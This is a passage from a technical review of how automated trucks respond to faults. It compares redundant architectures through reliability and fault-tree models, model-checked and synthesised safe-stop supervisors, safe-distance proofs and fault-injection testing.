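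The last column of the ranking covers trucks that keep going until they stop for good, with no time limit. In the layered design, the first failure is in the safing layer about half the time. The truck then drives on until the primary layer also fails, which leaves only the stored stop. In the layout by channel, roughly a quarter of first failures lead to the stored stop, and most of the others lead to a controlled stop by a working channel. The layered design therefore does worse in the long run, although it is safer for the first 35,000 hours. As $t$ grows, $S(t)$ approaches the chance of ending safely, so the safety curves of the layered design and AD-EYE must cross some time after that.

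AD-EYE also tries to stop after most first failures, and it ends safely slightly more often than the layout by channel. Drago and colleagues suggest that the layout by channel makes more emergency transitions, each of which can go wrong.

### What changes the results

Raising the success rate of the stored stop makes a safe ending more likely for every layout, especially for AD-EYE and the layout by channel, which use it more. It doesn't affect how long any layout stays in service, because the truck's trip ends whether or not the stop succeeds. Raising the success rate from 85% to 95% would cut the unsafe endings caused by a silent monitor by two thirds. A manufacturer that chooses an early-stopping layout should therefore spend part of what it saves on a better last resort, such as the continually updated hydraulic stop that Duerr and colleagues designed.

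A larger share of erratic failures makes unsafe endings more likely for the layered design and, to a lesser degree, for voting. It has little effect on how AD-EYE and the layout by channel end up, but it keeps them in service longer. AD-EYE stays in service longer partly because nothing checks the output of its fallback, Channel 2b. The truck can therefore keep driving with an undetected erratic fallback, in which case the extra time in service is not an improvement.

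When Drago and colleagues raised the share of common-cause failures, which strike several parts together, the mean time to failure increased and the split between safe and unsafe endings barely changed. In their model, the total failure rate stays fixed, so more shared failures mean fewer separate ones. The stored stop also works equally often however many channels have failed. In a real truck, a power fault that disables every channel could damage the stored stop as well, so the result does not show that common causes are harmless.

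### What the model leaves out

The model doesn't include repairs, so a truck that loses its safing layer drives on without it for thousands of hours. A real operator would repair it that night or that week. Repairs would remove much of the layered design's long-run disadvantage, because few trucks would suffer a second failure within a day or two. Voting would benefit for the same reason. Trucks that stopped because two healthy channels disagreed could also return to service, whereas in the model they stay stopped permanently.

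The model also leaves out the delay between a fault and its detection. This favours layouts that switch to a fallback over layouts that use voting, since a real truck can leave its lane while the monitor is still confirming the fault.

The model also leaves out intermediate degraded modes, which are what a safety policy adds. A truck in the model drives normally, carries out a stop or has ended its service. It can't continue at 60 km/h in the right-hand lane, although doing so would reduce the harm from a second failure and give a layout that stops the truck early another option. The comparison therefore covers layouts with very simple policies, and a better policy could change their ranking.

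Drago and colleagues also assume that all complex parts fail at the same rate and that every controlled stop is safe, even if the truck stops in a live lane. A fallback with fewer sensors and simpler software might be more dependable than a full driving channel. They agreed the parameter values with the working group that selected the layouts, and they have not compared the results with real vehicles. They expect the relative trends to hold but treat the size of the differences as indicative.

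### Comparing variants with fault trees

Engineers can also use probabilities to compare small changes to one design. A probabilistic fault tree shows the combinations of failures that can cause a dangerous event and the probability of each combination. Kölbl and Leue (2018) generate such trees automatically in *Automated Functional Safety Analysis of Automated Driving Systems*. Engineers describe how each part behaves when it works and when it fails, and the QuantUM tool searches the system's possible states for the shortest sequences of events that lead to the danger.

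Their example has a main computer, a backup computer with simpler versions of the driving functions, and a third computer built to a higher safety standard. A small program selects which of the two planned paths the vehicle follows. This program runs on the safety computer in the first variant and on the backup computer in the second, and the hardware is otherwise the same. Kölbl and Leue assumed $10^{-4}$ faults per hour for the main and backup computers and $10^{-8}$ for the safety computer, and calculated the chance that the ADS would stop supplying driving commands during a one-hour drive.

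| Design | Chance of losing driving commands in one hour |
|---|---|
| Selection on the safety computer | $1.3 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Selection on the backup computer | $4.3 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Selection on the backup computer, with better fault detection and error handling | $5.6 \times 10^{-8}$ |

Moving the program that decides which channel drives onto the backup computer made the failure about 330 times as likely. In the first variant, an undetected fault in the backup computer is dangerous only if the main channel also fails. In the second, the same fault is dangerous on its own because it also disables that program.

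The last row of the table combines two improvements. Raising the share of detected hardware faults from 99% to 99.99% did little by itself, because the selection program failed to handle one in ten of the newly detected errors. The large gain came when Kölbl and Leue also raised the share of errors that the program handles from 90% to 99%. Even with both improvements, the second variant was four times as likely to fail as the unimproved first variant.

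The exact ratio depends on the assumed fault rates, and Kölbl and Leue present such figures mainly to compare variants when precise rates are unavailable. The direction of the result is more robust, since one fault is more likely than two. But engineers need to choose the measure carefully. Kölbl and Leue also calculated how likely the emergency mode was to be unavailable or to fail within ten seconds of its activation. By this measure the second variant looked marginally better, at $6.2 \times 10^{-9}$ against $6.4 \times 10^{-9}$, because it more often failed without entering the emergency mode.

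### How the policy decides which hardware is needed

Both studies keep the response to a fault fixed and vary the architecture. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, also vary the response. They ask which parts a level 4 vehicle needs if the policy lets it drive on after a given fault, and which it needs if the policy only requires it to stop.

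Their vehicle is synthetic. It has eight sensors, two computers, two networks, two power supplies and four steering and braking actuators, and it drives in six urban conditions that include night, rain and fog. Each sensor has a score for each task, such as judging relative speed, and poor weather lowers the score. Overlapping sensors combine according to

$$\varphi = 1 - \prod_e (1 - q_e)$$

where $q_e$ is the contribution of sensor $e$. A second sensor therefore adds something, but less than it would alone. For judging relative speed in fog, a radar with a full view contributes 0.90, a lidar 0.33 and a camera 0.18.

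After a fault, the policy requires either degraded driving or a stop. The remaining sensors must keep 70% of the original perception performance for degraded driving and 50% for a stop. Ferreira and Fallahi apply this test to the whole vehicle and to each direction (front, rear, left and right). They calculate costs only for designs that pass.

Under the baseline policy, the vehicle had to keep driving after any sensor fault. It passed every test for the vehicle as a whole but failed six directional ones. The worst case was judging relative speed ahead in fog after the radars had failed. The remaining sensors could still measure speed, but not well enough in the forward direction.

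Ferreira and Fallahi left the hardware unchanged and varied the policy. They considered five kinds of sensor fault: camera failure, lidar failure, radar failure, misalignment and dirt. A policy could respond to each with degraded driving or a stop, which gives $2^5 = 32$ policies. Only four made the vehicle acceptable. All four required a stop after a camera, lidar or radar failure and differed only in how they treated misalignment and dirt.

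The same sensors were therefore sufficient under one policy but not under another. A manufacturer with the baseline policy would have to buy more forward sensing, while one that accepts more stops would not. Two of the four policies even allowed the vehicle to do without its rear camera. A company that chooses its hardware before writing its policy may have already determined which faults will strand the vehicle.

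The model includes only two responses to a sensor fault, but a real policy can also reduce speed. A vehicle that slows down in fog needs less sensor range and has more time to judge a closing gap, so engineers might justify a threshold below 70%. The vehicle could then continue at lower speed without extra sensors.

### What the 5.55% saving means

Ferreira and Fallahi next looked for cheaper versions of the vehicle under the four acceptable policies. The rear camera was the only part they could remove, and none of the 612 cases in which they removed two parts passed. Moving sensors or merging their functions worked better than removing parts. Of 192 cases that merged two sensors of the same kind, 130 passed.

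Under one set of assumed prices, the cheapest design merged the rear lidar into the front one and cut the lifetime cost by 5.55%, including hardware, integration, validation, maintenance and the work of making the change. When Ferreira and Fallahi varied the cost assumptions 5,000 times, the design saved money every time, but the median saving was 4.8% and the smallest was 0.7%.

The saving requires changing four of the policy's five responses from driving on to stopping, so the vehicle could continue after only one kind of sensor fault. The calculation leaves out the cost of towing, downtime and interrupted trips from those stops. If the vehicle's architecture cost €100,000 over its life and each extra stop cost €1,000 (both figures invented), six extra stops would use up the saving.

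The merger is also uncertain. In the formula, the front lidar takes over half of the rear lidar's abilities, including half of its view to the rear, but a real sensor at the front of a truck cannot see through the trailer. The cost model includes an upgrade of the front unit, but Ferreira and Fallahi state that the transfer is an abstract parameter and does not show that one physical sensor can replace the other. The 5.55% is best read as an example of the method. The finding that the policy changes which hardware passes is more useful, because it follows from requiring less of a vehicle that only has to stop.

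### Full duplication or cheaper backups

Under an early-stopping policy, the backup only has to be able to stop the vehicle, not finish the trip. Fu and colleagues expect their simple safety and emergency channels to cost less than three full channels, but acknowledge they have no empirical evidence for this.

Unequal channels also need logic for handing control between them, which does not appear in a list of parts. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* warns that such logic in redundant systems adds complexity and new ways to fail, and that research on safety algorithms seldom covers these problems. The same warning applies to voting schemes.

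Adding identical parts does not always make a vehicle last longer, either. Julitz, Tordeux and Löwer (2022), in *Reliability of fault-tolerant system architectures for automated driving systems*, compared combinations of sensors and processors, assuming $10^{-4}$ failures per hour for each processor and no repairs. At that rate, a system that needs two of its three processors to agree is more reliable than a single processor for about the first 6,900 hours and less reliable after that. If $r$ is the chance that one processor still works, the chance that at least two of three do is $3r^2 - 2r^3$, which is lower than $r$ once $r$ falls below one half. A system that needs two of four stays more reliable than a single processor until about 14,600 hours.

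These results seem to contradict Drago and colleagues, who found that voting ran longest. The results differ because Drago and colleagues let the truck drive on with a single surviving channel, while Julitz and colleagues count the system as failed when fewer than two processors agree. Requiring agreement keeps the system able to check itself but makes it stop earlier. Julitz and colleagues found that designs able to run on any one part lasted longest, but rejected them because such designs cannot check their own inputs. They recommend more research on systems that need two of four parts, and leave open whether the gain justifies the extra parts.

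Another way to cut costs is to let backups share computers with less important software. Weiss, Younessi and Steinhorst (2023), in *Reliability Analysis of Gracefully Degrading Automotive Systems*, simulated ten computers running 40 programs, some of them safety-critical. With active redundancy, a second copy of each critical program runs all the time. With their passive approach, the second copy stays idle until a failure, when the vehicle shuts down a non-critical program and starts the copy.

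Critical programs were equally reliable under passive and active redundancy. With a balanced mix of critical and non-critical programs, the passive approach needed 80% less extra computing capacity. But non-critical programs were less reliable under the passive approach, because a failure elsewhere in the vehicle could shut them down. When 30 of the 40 programs were critical, the mean time to failure of the non-critical ones was 55.6% shorter than under active redundancy.

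The placement of the copies mattered even more than their number. When the simulation placed the parts of each program at random, a critical program with two copies was spread over 6.5 computers on average. When it kept the parts together, a program with no backup ran almost entirely on one computer and lasted longer than the scattered program with two copies, because it depended on fewer computers that could fail. Keeping each copy's parts together, with the two copies on two computers where possible, gave the best results.

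Weiss and colleagues used artificially generated programs and computers that fail silently, so their percentages will not carry over directly to a real vehicle. A truck with an empty cab would probably save less, since it has little entertainment or comfort software to shut down. The idle copy also has to start within the fault-tolerant time interval, so it cannot take over steering at 80 km/h unless another part can hold the truck in its lane meanwhile. It could still restore a lost backup while the main channel is driving, which would shorten the time during which one more failure could cause a crash.

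## Proving that the switching logic is correct

A truck with reliable parts is still unsafe if its policy puts it in the wrong mode. Testing rarely exposes such mistakes because they may appear only when certain faults and messages arrive in a certain order. Model checking examines every order. Engineers describe the policy as a finite set of states with steps between them and specify a property that should hold. A program called a model checker then explores every state the policy can reach. It either confirms the property or returns a trace, which is a sequence of steps that leads to a violation.

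### A policy with three modes and two faults

Suppose a truck has a main computer and a backup computer, and either can fail permanently. In Nominal the main computer drives. In Pull Over the backup takes the truck to the shoulder. In Blind Stop stored hydraulic pressure brakes the truck without either computer. The policy has two rules:

1. If the main computer fails, switch to Pull Over.
2. If the backup fails during Pull Over, switch to Blind Stop.

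A state consists of the mode and the set of failed computers, which gives 3 × 4 = 12 conceivable states. The checker starts with the fault-free truck, follows every possible step, and reaches five of the 12 states.

| State | Mode | Failed computers | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nominal | None | 2 if the main computer fails, 3 if the backup fails |
| 2 | Pull Over | Main | 4 if the backup fails |
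| 3 | Nominal | Backup | 5 if the main computer fails |
| 4 | Blind Stop | Both | None |
| 5 | Pull Over | Both | None |

The property to check is that a failed computer never drives. Temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic, expresses it as

$$\Box\,\big((\text{Nominal} \Rightarrow \text{main works}) \land (\text{Pull Over} \Rightarrow \text{backup works})\big)$$

where $\Box$ means "always". State 5 breaks the property, and the trace is short: the backup fails, then the main computer fails. Rule 1 sends the truck to Pull Over although the backup is already dead. Rule 2 doesn't help, because the backup failed before Pull Over began. An engineer who tested the two faults in the opposite order would have seen the truck stop correctly.

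The fix is to apply rule 1 only while the backup works and to switch to Blind Stop otherwise. The checker then reaches four states, and the property holds in all of them.

Engineers also check that something good eventually happens. With $\Diamond$ for "eventually", the requirement that the truck stops after any fault is

$$\Box\,(\text{fault} \Rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{stopped})$$

The repaired policy violates this property, because a truck in state 3 can keep driving in Nominal forever. The counterexample is now an endless run instead of a single bad state, and such properties usually take longer to check. Whether the counterexample reveals a mistake depends on what the designers wanted, since some would let a truck without a backup finish its trip.

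### Five requirements and a billion states

Fu and colleagues checked their five-mode policy in the same way. Their model has 746 lines of mCRL2, a language for describing parallel processes that exchange messages, and 71 lines of formulas for the requirements. It contains seven kinds of state machine: the main and ODD sensors, the safety sensors, the driving software, the function monitor, the computer monitor, the safety controller and the actuators. None has more than ten states, but the computer monitor has 167 transitions, more than the other six kinds together.

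Faults enter the model as actions, so the checker can try a permitted fault at every point where it could occur. Messages enter and leave the networks in separate steps and can overtake each other. The requirements, in plain words, are:

1. The system never deadlocks.
2. Exactly one component controls the vehicle at any time, and it has no fault.
3. Nominal gives way to Detour, Comfort Stop or Safe Stop when necessary.
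4. Detour gives way to Emergency Stop when necessary.
5. Comfort Stop gives way to Safe Stop or Emergency Stop, as the fault demands.

The formula for the first is

$$[\mathit{true}^*]\,\langle \mathit{true} \rangle\, \mathit{true}$$

Square brackets stand for "after every" and angle brackets for "there is some", so the formula means that after every sequence of actions, there is some action the system can still take.

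The formula for the fourth requirement is weaker than the wording suggests. If a vehicle has entered Detour and then suffers another fault in a sensor, the driving software or a monitor, the formula requires only that an emergency stop command remain possible until the system sends one. A system that could always send the command but kept doing other things first would satisfy the formula. To conclude that the truck will brake, we must also assume that the system doesn't put off a possible step for ever. Even with that assumption, the formula sets no deadline.

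Fu and colleagues report three sizes for the model, which belong to different versions.

| Version | States | Transitions |
|---|---|---|
| All seven kinds of machine in parallel, no configuration given | Over 2 million | Over 2 billion |
| Early version with room for three messages in each network buffer | 215 million | 2.92 billion |
| Final version with two main computers, two virtual machines on each and the same buffers | Over 1 billion | Over 10 billion |

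The first row has about 1,000 transitions per state, compared with 14 and 10 in the other rows, so one of its figures may be a misprint. The final version met all five requirements, and checking it took several days on a powerful server.

### The deadlock that needed three messages

The early version met every requirement when Fu and colleagues checked it with room for one message in each network buffer, and then with room for two. With room for three, the tools ran for more than ten consecutive days and found a deadlock.

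In the failing trace, a safety sensor fails, and the safety controller sends diagnostic messages about it until they fill the primary network. Then the safety controller fails too. The main computer's monitor detects this and tries to send the command for Detour over the same network, which has no room. The monitor is supposed to clear the waiting messages by receiving them, but the model doesn't let it do so while it has a command to send, so neither the command nor the messages can move. With smaller buffers, the diagnostics never stayed in the network long enough to cause this.

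Stepping through the trace in a simulator quickly showed that some transitions were missing. Fu and colleagues added them so that the monitor can receive diagnostics while its own command is waiting.

A road test would have been unlikely to reveal this deadlock, since it takes two faults and a full network within a short time. A real truck would have stayed in Nominal with no working backup and no way to announce it. It would still be a mistake to rely too much on the final result, because a policy that was correct with two messages failed with three, and nobody has shown that the repaired one works with four. Real networks may hold many more. The final model also has only two computers, so the same caution applies to systems with more.

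### What happens when an assumption fails

Fu and colleagues list the assumptions that kept the model small enough to check. The most important is that monitors detect every fault. If a monitor misses a corrupted planner, it sends no trigger, and the truck stays in Nominal with a faulty component in control. This immediately violates the second requirement, and no switching rule can correct it. At 99% diagnostic coverage, the proof doesn't cover one dangerous failure in a hundred. The policy also can't distinguish false alarms from faults. A false report about the safety controller followed by a false report about a main sensor would move a healthy truck into Detour and then into blind braking.

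The model also treats every fault as permanent. Suppose the safety controller freezes for half a second and then recovers. By then, the main computer's monitor has registered it as failed and switched to Detour. If a main sensor fails next, the monitor orders an Emergency Stop, while the recovered safety controller may start a Comfort Stop. Two components would then send commands to the brakes. To prevent this, a real design would have to lock out the recovered safety controller until someone had checked it.

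The model does not include power failures. Fu and colleagues argue that monitors would detect a partial loss of power through missing heartbeats, and the policy could then respond as it does to any other component that stops sending them. This works when one computer loses power. But if a short circuit disables both the main computer and the safety controller, no component can carry out any of the five modes.

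Fu and colleagues also assume that the secondary network never fails, although both Comfort Stop and Safe Stop depend on it. They justify this by the network's simpler design and limited functions. If the network failed during a Comfort Stop, the safety controller could no longer steer or brake, but it would still respond correctly to the main monitor's queries over the primary network, so the monitor would not start an Emergency Stop. If it failed during a Safe Stop, nothing could brake the truck, because the main computer has no power in that state. The safety controller monitors the secondary network, so engineers could add a rule that switches the truck to Detour if only this network fails.

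In the check, the networks inside each chip are assumed to have unlimited capacity and never fail. The one deadlock that the check found came from a full network, so it could have missed another inside a chip.

The safety controller, its sensors and both networks between the computers must fail silently if they fail. A safety sensor that reported wrong distances during a Comfort Stop could guide the truck into a parked car. An erratic safety controller would be worse, because it could cut power to a healthy main computer and then drive the truck itself, with nothing left to overrule it. The high integrity that Fu and colleagues require of the safety controller therefore supports the proof as well as the hardware.

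In Fu and colleagues' model, switching takes no time and always succeeds. In a real truck, the safety controller could fail after cutting the main computer's power but before taking control. The model doesn't include that moment, so the checker can't examine it. The checker also can't show that a switch finishes within the fault-tolerant time interval, because the model has no clock. Fu and colleagues list timing as future work.

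The model also leaves out fault combinations that no degraded mode can handle, such as losing the safety controller and then the primary network. This weakens the second requirement considerably, since a healthy component always stays in control partly because the model excludes these combinations. To apply the result to a truck, engineers would need to estimate how often they occur.

The last assumption, that the vehicle is safe as soon as Safe Stop or Emergency Stop begins, is reasonable for independent faults. At $10^{-5}$ failures per hour, the chance that another part fails during the 5.6 seconds of braking is about $1.6 \times 10^{-8}$. The chance is much higher if the first fault is spreading, for example as heat from a burning cable.

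Even so, the proof covers cases that tests can't. It shows that the logic never deadlocks or leaves a failed component in control, whatever the order of the permitted faults and with any delay of up to three messages.

### A safe-stop supervisor on a test vehicle

Krook, Svensson and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Formal Verification of a Safe Stop Supervisor*, checked a smaller policy and then ran it on KTH's Research Concept Vehicle, a custom-built electric car. The car had to drive itself from one car park to another by road. Its supervisor requests paths from one planner in car parks and from another on roads. If the GPS or either planner fails, the supervisor activates a safe-stop planner, which picks the best collision-free stopping path from a library computed in advance. If the safe-stop planner finds no path, the supervisor orders full braking. Mohan and Törngren were among the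 developers of the safe-stop planner.

Krook and colleagues wrote seven requirements in temporal logic. Among other things, the vehicle must always end at its goal, in a safe stop or in an emergency stop. It may never pass the end of a path without having the next one. It may make a safe stop by the roadside only after an error, and an emergency stop only if the safe stop has also failed. The model checker SPIN proved all seven requirements in 247 seconds, 136 of which went to the requirement about how every trip ends.

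They also used SPIN to check a property that should be false, namely that the vehicle never reaches its goal. SPIN refuted it in 0.6 seconds. This check is useful because a model in which the vehicle never moves would satisfy most safety requirements.

To test whether the model matched the vehicle, Krook and colleagues proposed running the same scenario in the checker's model, in two simulations and on the real car, then comparing the sequence of states. When they injected a GPS failure on the road, the safe-stop planner took over and stopped the vehicle beside the road, both in simulation and on the real car. A single scenario can't rule out mismatches that it doesn't trigger.

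The proof covers when the supervisor activates a stop. Krook and colleagues assume that the controller can follow its path and that the emergency brake always works. They leave detection, and how to guarantee a safe stop after an actuator failure, to future research. The safe-stop planner may also find no path at the critical moment. The car would then probably stop in a live lane while still satisfying every requirement. They suggest storing an earlier stopping manoeuvre for such cases.

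### Generating a supervisor from its requirements

Krook and colleagues translated their supervisor into SPIN's language by hand, so a mistake in the translation, or a later change to only one version, would invalidate the proof. In *Formal Synthesis of Safe Stop Tactical Planners for an Automated Vehicle*, Krook, Kianfar and Fabian (2020) tried to avoid this through synthesis, in which software derives the supervisor from the requirements.

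They used two tools, Supremica and TuLiP. Supremica starts with everything the vehicle could do and removes the choices that could lead to a forbidden state or a dead end. It can't remove events such as sensor failures, because a supervisor can't prevent them. In the toy policy, it would keep both failures but remove the choice of Pull Over when the backup has failed. TuLiP treats the problem as a game between the planner and its surroundings, and looks for a strategy that meets the requirements against every permitted sequence of moves by the surroundings.

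For the last part of the trip, from the road to the parking space, Supremica produced a supervisor with 116 states and TuLiP produced one with 73, each in less than a second. Supremica's supervisor permits every safe choice, so engineers still have to add a way to choose among them, which TuLiP's already includes.

The vehicle was supposed to use emergency braking only when no safe stop was available, but the formal requirement omitted that condition. Supremica's supervisor allowed both responses after a sensor failure, so the error was visible on inspection. TuLiP's supervisor happened to choose the safe stop whenever one was available, which hid the error. In another case, TuLiP produced an unintended solution that stopped the car by deleting its path, ignoring the distance a moving car needs to brake. Krook and colleagues added a requirement to forbid this.

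Both errors were in the requirements, and a generated supervisor is correct only with respect to its requirements. Krook and colleagues found the errors by reading the results, which is feasible with 73 states but hardly with thousands. When requirements contradict each other, the tools return an empty result without explaining why.

Synthesis also required a cruder model. SPIN had checked the handwritten supervisor against a simple simulation of the car's speed and position. In the synthesised versions, the car is either stopped or driving, because including paths of every length would have created too many states. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* identifies this as a basic limit of such methods, since it remains hard to validate that a discrete guarantee holds for a vehicle in a high-speed emergency stop. One clear advantage of synthesis is that engineers must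 separate what they assume about the surroundings from what the supervisor guarantees, which are easily mixed in a handwritten program.

### Removing false alarms between a doer and a checker

Another proof, in *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation* by Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević, deals with a monitor that rejects safe paths. A commander plans the paths and the monitor checks them, each using its own map of the free space around the vehicle. The monitor's map is less precise, so if it shows a parked van half a metre too wide, the monitor may reject a path that passes the van safely.

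Their remedy is to send the monitor's map to the commander, which plans only within the space that both maps show as free:

$$F_{merged} = F_{com} \cap F_{mon}$$

The commander's path then fits the monitor's map by construction. A faulty monitor can't lead the commander into danger, because the intersection never contains space that the commander's own map excludes. The drawback is a more cautious path. In their example, the vehicle has to move to the leftmost lane because the merged map blocks the other three.

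The proof compares this design with an ideal system that never fails. Mehmed and colleagues leave sensor data, free space and paths as abstract types, so the result doesn't depend on a particular planner. The model then has infinitely many possible states, and a checker can't list them. They use k-induction instead. The checker first confirms the property for every state reachable in fewer than $k$ steps. It then shows, for every chain of steps in the model, that

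$$P(s_0) \land P(s_1) \land \dots \land P(s_{k-1}) \Rightarrow P(s_k)$$

so the property, once established, can never stop holding. An expert built the model and proof in less than a month, and the check itself takes seconds.

The researchers had expected the output to either match the ideal path or be empty; an empty output hands control to a backup. The checker found a counterexample in which a faulty commander produced a different path that the monitor still accepted because it was good enough. The researchers added this case to the property.

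The final result is that if the commander works, the system behaves ideally unless the monitor is faulty. This rules out false alarms between two healthy parts. However, Mehmed and colleagues define a healthy commander as one that finds a path acceptable to a healthy monitor. If the monitor's hardware works but it mistakes spray for an obstacle across every lane, the merged map contains no way forward and the truck has to stop. Whether this counts as a false alarm or a faulty monitor is partly a matter of definition. The proof also excludes missed dangers and assumes that only one part fails at a time.

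### Proofs that include distance and speed

A checker that treats paths as abstract objects can't show that a manoeuvre avoids a collision. For that, a proof needs distances and speeds. Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, base theirs on RSS, the safe-distance formulas that Fu and colleagues also rely on. The rule for following another vehicle requires a gap larger than

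$$d = \max\left(0,\; \frac{v_r + u}{2}\,\rho + \frac{u^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right), \qquad u = v_r + a\rho$$

where $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, $\rho$ is the response time, $a$ is the greatest acceleration of the rear vehicle during that time and $u$ is the speed it has then reached. The rear vehicle brakes at the rate $b_r$, and $b_f$ is the hardest braking of the vehicle in front.

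Suppose a truck follows a car, both at 80 km/h. The truck takes 0.5 seconds to respond and may accelerate at up to 1 m/s² during that time. If the truck then brakes at 4 m/s² and the car brakes at 8 m/s², the required gap is about 45 m. A brake fault that reduces the truck's braking rate to 3 m/s² increases the required gap to 66 m. A truck 50 m behind the car therefore has a sufficient gap before the fault but not after it, even though the distance between the vehicles hasn't changed. A proof that assumes the truck starts with the larger gap no longer applies. Engineers would need to keep the larger gap before any fault occurs, or prove that a different response is safe for a truck that starts too close.

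Eberhart and colleagues write each claim in the form

$$A : [P]\;\alpha\;[Q] : G$$

If the manoeuvre $\alpha$ starts when $P$ is true and the assumption $A$ holds throughout, then $\alpha$ keeps $G$ true throughout and finishes with $Q$ true. For a pull-over, $P$ includes the required gaps, $Q$ means that the vehicle stands at the chosen place on the shoulder, and $G$ means that it hasn't come too close to anyone. The logic's rules combine proofs of the parts into a proof of the whole. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) gives the basic step: if one manoeuvre leads from situation $X$ to $Y$ and the next from $Y$ to $Z$, together they lead from $X$ to $Z$. Every driving scenario needs its own rule and proof, so doing this by hand is unmanageable.

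The case study arranges three controllers in layers. An ordinary planner drives the vehicle. One backup can pull over to a chosen place, provided that the other vehicles keep constant speeds. If they don't, a simpler backup takes over and only avoids collisions. The proof guarantees that the vehicle reaches the shoulder safely if the others keep their speeds. Otherwise, it guarantees only that the vehicle avoids collisions, as long as vehicles behind it keep their distance.

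The system can also return control to a less restricted controller. This creates a gap in the proof, because the vehicle might switch back and forth forever without finishing the manoeuvre. Eberhart and colleagues propose either a counter that limits the number of switches or timers that require a minimum stay in the backup and prevent switching back after a set time. For the full layered design, they prove that the vehicle stays safe during the manoeuvre and reaches the shoulder if the manoeuvre ends, but they don't prove that it must end.

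They then simulated the layers around a research planner from Mazda. No run ended in a collision, and the vehicle reached its stopping place whenever the other cars didn't brake. In one run, the vehicle was accelerating to merge ahead of a car in the next lane when the car in front of the vehicle braked for half a second. The collision-avoiding backup took over and slowed the vehicle. Once the braking ended, the pull-over controller resumed and completed the same merge. When the front car braked for two seconds, the vehicle merged behind the car in the next lane instead and still reached the shoulder.

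In this study the assumption that fails is about traffic, but the same logic could describe a sensor fault. An engineer could add a working radar to the first backup's assumption and prove that the second backup is safe with cameras alone. The second proof would need a bound on the cameras' distance error, because the RSS rule assumes exact positions and speeds.

### Connecting the proof to the running code

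Recent work focuses on the gap between a verified model and the software in the vehicle. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) includes a small mode switch for a machine that isn't a road vehicle. The switch sets the machine's speed command to 2 when the radiation level is green, 1 when it is amber and 0 when it is red. A refinement check tests whether every sequence of events that the design can produce also appears in the specification. This check rules out a wrong speed command but not a missing one, so a design that did nothing would pass. Engineers need to verify a further property to show that the machine does slow down.

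*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes CopilotVerifier, a tool that proves that the C code generated for a monitor matches the monitor's specification. NASA's Langley Research Center flew such monitors on drones, where they warned in advance of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. Random tests, not proofs, supplied the evidence that the monitors wouldn't crash or use too much time and memory. The same method could be used to verify the code that detects the triggers in a truck's safety policy.

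*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) takes a third approach to verifying the open-source driving system Autoware. Proving anything directly about its path-following code was too difficult, partly because the equations contain trigonometric functions. Ishii instead used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that a simpler model, which allows any steering and acceleration within certain conditions, reaches its target point within a stated tolerance. A monitor then checks recorded runs of the real code against those conditions. Wherever the conditions hold, the proved result applies to the real code too.

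In simulation, Autoware reached its targets to within about 0.2 to 0.4 m in position and 0.8 m/s in speed. A sideways error of 0.4 m would use up most of the margin of a truck with half a metre to spare on each side of its lane. Ishii tested one simple journey on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo and examined the recordings afterwards. The experiments included no faults or mode changes. Using the method for a safety policy would require a separate set of conditions for each degraded mode, and the monitor would have to run while the truck is driving.

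## Testing the policy with injected faults

Fu and colleagues' proof assumes that monitors detect every fault, that control passes instantly from one computer to another, and that the vehicle is safe as soon as it starts to stop. Engineers can check all three assumptions through fault injection, in which they cause a fault in a simulated or real vehicle and measure the response. Unlike the proof, a test can include the monitor's real delay, the computers' real timing and other traffic. According to *A retargetable fault injection framework for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, ISO 26262 recommends fault injection for designing components and whole systems.

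### One scene, two runs

To test the policy entry for a failed front radar, engineers need to specify the fault, its severity, its start time, its duration and the traffic scene. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) presents an open-source toolkit that grades many sensor faults as mild, moderate, severe or extreme. The toolkit applies each fault to consecutive frames and leaves clean frames before and after.

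Engineers then run the same scene with and without the fault. Suppose a car cuts in and the truck comes within 7 m of it. If the truck also comes within 7 m in the fault-free run, the problem is in the planner. If the fault-free gap is 18 m, the fault reduced the gap by 11 m. Any fault alarm during the fault-free run is a false alarm.

| Measurement | What engineers record | What they compare it with |
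|---|---|---|
| Detection time | From the start of the fault to the confirmed alarm | Its share of the fault-tolerant time interval |
| Switching time | From the alarm to the first command that obeys the new mode | Its share of the same interval |
| Distance to others | The smallest gap to any road user | The gap in the fault-free run |
| Stopping place | Lane position, and how far away approaching drivers can see the truck | The place the policy requires |

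A safe test run is evidence for the policy only if the injected fault took effect, because a run in which the fault never activates tests only ordinary driving. *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018) distinguishes activated faults, which start to produce wrong data, from manifested faults, which change the system's output.

Engineers can also use fault injection to estimate the fault-tolerant time interval. They repeat a scene with the protective response switched off and record how long the truck takes to leave its lane or hit something. They use the shortest time across all the scenes as the estimate.

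### Why random faults waste most runs

In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Jha, Banerjee and colleagues ran 5,000 random injections over several weeks on driving systems from NVIDIA and Baidu, and none created a hazard. Of the single flipped bits, 1.93% led to wrong commands to the actuators, and the vehicle recovered every time. Another 7.35% of the injections crashed or froze the software, which a backup computer should be able to handle.

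Most faults did no harm, for three reasons. The software recalculates its commands many times a second, so a brief error soon disappears. Filters smooth out sudden changes in sensor data and commands. On an empty road, even a wrong command may be harmless.

Jha and colleagues therefore searched for combinations of fault and scene that would be dangerous. They defined a safety potential

$$\delta = d_{safe} - d_{stop}$$

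where $d_{safe}$ is the distance the vehicle can travel without hitting anything and $d_{stop}$ is the distance it needs to stop. A fault is critical if $\delta$ is positive without it and zero or negative with it. To predict $\delta$ without running every test, they used a Bayesian network, a model of how an error in one variable changes the probabilities of others. The network follows the structure of the driving software, from perception to commands.

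Testing all 98,400 faults, each of which set one of the software's outputs to its minimum or maximum, would have taken 615 days. The search picked out 561 of them in less than four hours, and 460 of these caused hazards when injected. All 460 occurred in 68 of the 7,200 scenes.

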